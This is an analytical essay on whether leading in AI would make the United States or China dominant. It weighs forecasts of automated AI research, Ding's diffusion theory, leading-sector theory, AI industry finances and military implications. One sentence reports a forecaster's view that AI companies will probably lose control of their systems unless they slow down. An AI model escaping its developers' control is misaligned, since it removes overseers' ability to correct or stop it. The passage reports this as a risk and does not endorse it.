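### Whether automated research would make a lead grow

Horowitz's article mostly leaves out general AI, which could handle most kinds of problem. He wrote that a race for it would matter only if the winner gained a clear reward, for example by securing lasting economic or military leadership before others could catch up. He thought this unlikely, because he did not expect general AI to arrive in a single step or any country to get that far ahead. In surveys he cited, only half of AI researchers expected an AI system to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

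AI has since advanced much faster than those researchers expected, and the main argument against Horowitz now concerns AI that does AI research. Such systems help produce better systems, which speed up research further. If this loop is strong, a country that starts it a few months before a rival could be far ahead by the time the rival follows.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give recent numbers for the argument in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They start from an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They now think that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI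 will probably become good enough that a company would do better with only AIs as researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

Suppose a leading country worked at 1.7 times the historical pace for a year while its rival stayed at the historical pace. The leader would make about twenty months of ordinary progress and the rival twelve, so a three-month gap would grow to more than eleven months. If the rival went through the same acceleration three months later, it would stay three months behind on the calendar, but those three months would contain more and more progress. In an extreme case, if ten years of progress took six months, a three-month delay would equal five years of progress.

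Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was skeptical of that extreme case in a discussion published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). For the loop to run on software alone, AI systems would have to keep finding much better uses for a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, and improvement would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before it stalled. Erdil thought the evidence too weak to expect this and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast with Lifland, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

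METR's estimate supports Lifland and colleagues' claim that AI already speeds up research in at least one company, but it does not settle their disagreement with Erdil about how long the acceleration can keep reinforcing itself. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extends the recent pace of progress without any further speed-up and still predicts fully automated research by the end of 2027, so the feedback loop matters mostly for what would happen after that.

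The American lead could last for years without explosive growth, even if Erdil's doubts are justified. If better software cannot replace more hardware, progress will depend on new chips and data centres, where the United States is furthest ahead.

Theft might also shrink a fast-growing lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train such an AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, raised the same danger in an interview published by Patel (2026), and argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Horowitz saw espionage as one of the few ways a rival could get a technology that nobody sells. But a rival that stole a model would still need the chips to run it on the same scale, so theft would remove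 only part of the lead.

Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably lose control of their systems within a couple of years unless they slow down substantially. If they lose control, neither country would have a lead to keep.

### Horowitz's later views

Horowitz worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, he still called AI a general-purpose technology and said it could be part of every military system within a decade. He distrusted sweeping predictions about its effects, which he thought would depend on how mature the technology was and what each side had.

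He also pointed out that a chatbot trained on internet text would not help detect a Russian missile launch faster, because that task needs specialised data. This fits his earlier view that some military uses would be hard to copy from commercial AI. He worried less about the United States than about nuclear states such as North Korea, whose weapons might not survive a first attack. Fear of a very fast, AI-assisted attack could push such a state to launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance.

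Horowitz and four co-editors wrote the introduction to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They praised a paper in which the political scientist James Fearon argues that general AI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. In his view, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. They also highlighted Karl Mueller's warning that beliefs can matter as much as capabilities, because a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might attack to prevent it.

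## Whether leading in a new technology has made countries dominant

Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions benefited the country that spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if another country led in the most celebrated new industry. He makes this case in a 2024 article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, and a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He disputes leading-sector theory, which has supporters besides Modelski and Thompson. The IMF review of his book credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with making the theory popular.

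In leading-sector theory, the country that pioneers a technology profits early, while it has no competitors. Ding expects the large gains to come decades after the invention, because firms first have to rebuild their factories and retrain their workers. By then every advanced country knows about the technology, so the advantage comes from spreading it through the economy rather than from inventing it. Ding also expects growth to come from many industries at once rather than from a few that grow very fast.

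Ding gives much of the credit to ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors can start a new industry, but fitting a technology to breweries, shipyards and banks takes many moderately skilled people. He calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, he explains that its form has changed over time, from evening lectures at Britain's mechanics' institutes to university degrees in computer science in the computer age.

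### Cotton, dyes and electronics

Ding notes that the growth of Britain's cotton industry slowed from the 1780s, before Britain pulled ahead of its rivals. He attributes Britain's lead to mechanisation, which spread machinery and the factory system to many other trades. Modelski and Thompson could accept these dates, since in their account the high growth of cotton and iron ended in 1792, and railways and steam then took over. The timing counts against the idea that one industry's early boom made Britain dominant, but less so against a theory of successive waves.

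Germany made over 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs in 1913, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. American factories used them to make interchangeable parts, and methods developed for making guns also worked for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

The Americans were also better than the Germans at spreading chemistry. German production depended on highly trained chemists who worked in small batches. Fang and Zhang (2025) note in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* that few other countries adopted this method. The United States made chemical engineering a separate discipline, and its engineers could use the same basic processes in many industries.

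This case is consistent with Modelski and Thompson's theory, because their American-led wave includes steel and electrical goods as well as chemicals. But it counts against the idea that leading in one advanced industry is enough to make a country dominant, as many people now expect of AI.

Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans feared that its economy would overtake theirs. But its growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, fell from 2.4 percent a year in the 1980s to 0.2 percent in the 1990s. American firms adopted computers faster and in more industries than Japanese firms did, and American productivity surged that decade.

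Japan is the best case for telling the two theories apart. Nineteenth-century Britain led in both innovation and diffusion, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Japan led in the new industries but did not match the United States in diffusion, and it did not become the leading economy. But Japan's property and stock market bubble also burst around 1990, so slow diffusion cannot be the only cause of the lost growth.

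### Ding's forecast for AI and his reviewers

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI. He finds China well behind in training software engineers and in how many businesses adopt new technology. People who expect China to win tend to look instead at measures of innovation, such as patents, scientific papers and research spending. Ding thinks American policymakers worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China.

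His theory supports controls on chips more strongly than secrecy about research, because a chip shortage slows both diffusion and innovation in China.

Daniel Drezner, whose earlier work tied hegemony to a near-monopoly on innovation, is now persuaded by Ding's argument that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he doubts that Ding's theory is much use for the future, because people recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. If green technology spread more widely than AI, a government that had trained engineers for AI might have trained the wrong ones.

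Ding replies that researchers can identify such technologies early, though not perfectly. One method is to search patents for words connected with a technology and count how many classes of invention they appear in. AI already seems to be one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has all three marks of a general-purpose technology. They also report that most firms use it lightly or not at all, so its diffusion is still at an early stage.

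Drezner's other practical objection is that politicians have little reason to prepare for a change of economic leadership if it begins decades before anyone can see it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived only in the following decade. Ding answers that the CHIPS and Science Act included long-term money for technical training. He adds that governments can at least use his theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers in the United States.

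Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Ding concedes that diffusion benefits scattered groups, while support for a favoured industry benefits fewer, more easily identified ones. This may help explain why governments keep choosing leading-sector policies even if Ding is right about the history.

David Kang, another political scientist, argues that Japan was too small to catch up. He puts its population at about a third of that of the United States, which Ding corrects to about half. Ding also replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.

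These two figures cannot have been calculated at the same prices. A country with half of another's population and 85 percent of its output per person would have little more than 40 percent of its total output. The higher figure probably reflects the strong yen, which made Japanese output look large in dollars. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States is weaker evidence against leading-sector theory than it appears. The collapse in Japan's productivity growth still needs an explanation, and Kang's is that the country was complacent and unwilling to reform its economy.

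Japan was held back by its smaller size, but China has four times the American population and would match American output at a quarter of American output per person. Ding objects that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also requires spending on welfare and domestic security. He estimates that China's economy is about 65 percent the size of the American one and that the productivity gap is wider. In China's favour, Kang cites a figure from Ding's own book that productivity gains accounted for 78 percent of Chinese growth from 1978 to 2007.

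Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who find the Japanese case convincing, want Ding to say in advance which kinds of training work. Otherwise, one can always cite the spread of technology in a country as evidence that its schools are effective. Ding admits he has not done so.

They also ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. Ding did not address this question, though it affects the core of his theory. He expects AI to spread slowly because people have to learn new skills and reorganise their work. If AI systems could do much of the engineering needed for firms to adopt AI, it would spread faster and a large supply of human engineers would matter less. Access to computing power would then matter more, which would favour the United States for a different reason from Ding's.

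### Fast growth without monopoly profits

AI companies are growing as fast as any leading sector the theory describes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, about 0.2 percent of US gross domestic product, though some of its customers are abroad.

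Anthropic's profits do not look like a monopolist's. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and stock pay, its profit margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent. Short-term computing contracts were expensive, and lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to charge less.

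One company's accounts cannot show where the whole industry's profits go. Anthropic attributes its loss mainly to the cost of computing, so its suppliers may be collecting much of what a pioneer would be expected to earn. American AI companies have also kept most of their domestic customers. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who use AI used open-source models, though they also see signs that the most intensive users are moving to open models.

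Investors expect large profits. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that it will average about 3.6 percent from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the American railway or electrification booms took.

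AI's effect on American output has been small so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

The main reason is imports. Spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Unlike the railways in Rostow's account, American data centres get much of their equipment from other countries, so part of the stimulus goes to the places that make the chips and servers. Meanwhile, other private investment in the United States has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

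Furman's estimate leaves out productivity gains from using AI. He believes these have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect is small so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before the current AI systems. They still think large and lasting gains are likely.

Ding would predict this kind of delay, since ChatGPT was released less than four years ago. The results are mixed for leading-sector theory, because the new industry is growing very fast but has not yet boosted the rest of the economy. Neither result is much evidence of how large AI's eventual effect will be.

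### A new industry or a sign of decline

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke sees the AI boom as a response to economic crisis rather than the basis of a new period of growth. He draws on the historical sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who argued that a leading power first expands production and trade. When profits there decline, investors move their money into finance, a stage Arrighi called the autumn of hegemony. As German and American competition grew in the late nineteenth century, for example, British investors turned to foreign lending and financial services.

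Timcke finds the same signs in AI: very high company valuations, heavy losses and dependence on outside money. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures support the point about outside money. He projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on leases, loans and joint ventures to pay for the rest.

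But a data centre is a productive asset, unlike a loan to a foreign government. Timcke accepts this and says the boom combines both kinds of expansion, so he does not declare that American hegemony is over. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He compares Anthropic's valuation with annual revenue of $5 billion, but the company now takes in more than three times that amount in three months.

Part of his argument depends on Marx's view that only labour creates surplus value, which most economists reject. His point about competition does not depend on that view. If rival companies and free models keep pushing prices down, AI companies may never earn back what they spend. That would hurt investors and weaken the leading-sector argument, but it would not necessarily prevent growth. For example, many investors in British railways lost their money in the 1840s, but the country still had the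 railways.

Timcke fears that a collapse could spread through the financial system, but Furman finds a milder result using the Federal Reserve's model. He estimates that if the construction boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

### From manufacturing to conquest

A country can have the leading economy without being the leading world power. Ding's theory explains why one economy overtakes another but does not extend to military power. The United States had overtaken the British economy before 1914, but in Modelski and Thompson's account it became the world power only after two world wars.

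In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, argues that countries are competing to adopt AI across their economies rather than engaging in an arms race. He links industry to conquest, using the industrial revolution to show what early adopters can gain.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1790 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | About a quarter | 62% |
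| China | About a third | 6% |
| India | About a quarter | Under 2% |

By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre also reports that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by only 7 percent.

These figures are good evidence that a large industrial lead can bring military power, but they cover a continent of rival states. Several European countries industrialised and built empires, and none dominated the rest. The closest parallel for AI would be a group of advanced countries pulling away from everyone else.

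European countries also made some of their conquests before they industrialized. They had taken much of the Americas before the first cotton mills, and Britain began its conquest of Bengal in the 1750s. British rule then contributed to the decline of Indian manufacturing, so some of the change in the table was a result of conquest rather than its cause. Russia ruled an enormous empire even though its economy lagged.

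### Leading without followers

Fang and Zhang argue that being ahead in a technology does not make a country a leader. By leadership they mean setting rules and standards that other countries choose to accept. The sprinter Usain Bolt was ahead of all his competitors for years, but they did not take directions from him.

They also deny that buying or copying a product amounts to following its maker. Japanese carmakers studied American factories and imported American machinery to compete with American firms, and eventually surpassed them. This is a problem for the Trump administration's plan to gain influence by exporting American AI systems. Customers may come to depend on the systems without accepting American leadership on anything else, and some may use them to build rivals.

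Huawei is Fang and Zhang's main example of technology without leadership. The Chinese company sold advanced telecommunications equipment at attractive prices, but the United States banned it and many other countries did the same. This suggests that a country's existing power can also affect whose technology spreads, since Washington was able to limit the spread of a rival's technology partly because it already had allies who would listen. Fang and Zhang expect the contest over AI to depend mostly on whether the United States or China can attract and keep followers.

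The political scientist Colin Kahl doubts that the AI contest will have a single winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he divides it into several competitions over the best models, computing power, the standards and products other countries use, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Success in one does not automatically bring success in the others.

Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. The American lead in models is much smaller, and in January 2026 he already considered it marginal for everyday tasks such as translation or routine programming. China could gain ground by selling slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and by putting it into machines and factories. Kahl thinks American sales of advanced chips to China make this more likely. He calls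 the result an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of AI.

In that world, leading-sector theory would favour the United States, which has the companies with the best models and most of the computing power. Ding's theory would favour whichever country used AI more widely. He expects that to be the United States as well, but Kahl's forecast of Chinese gains in factories and robots is a reason to doubt that.
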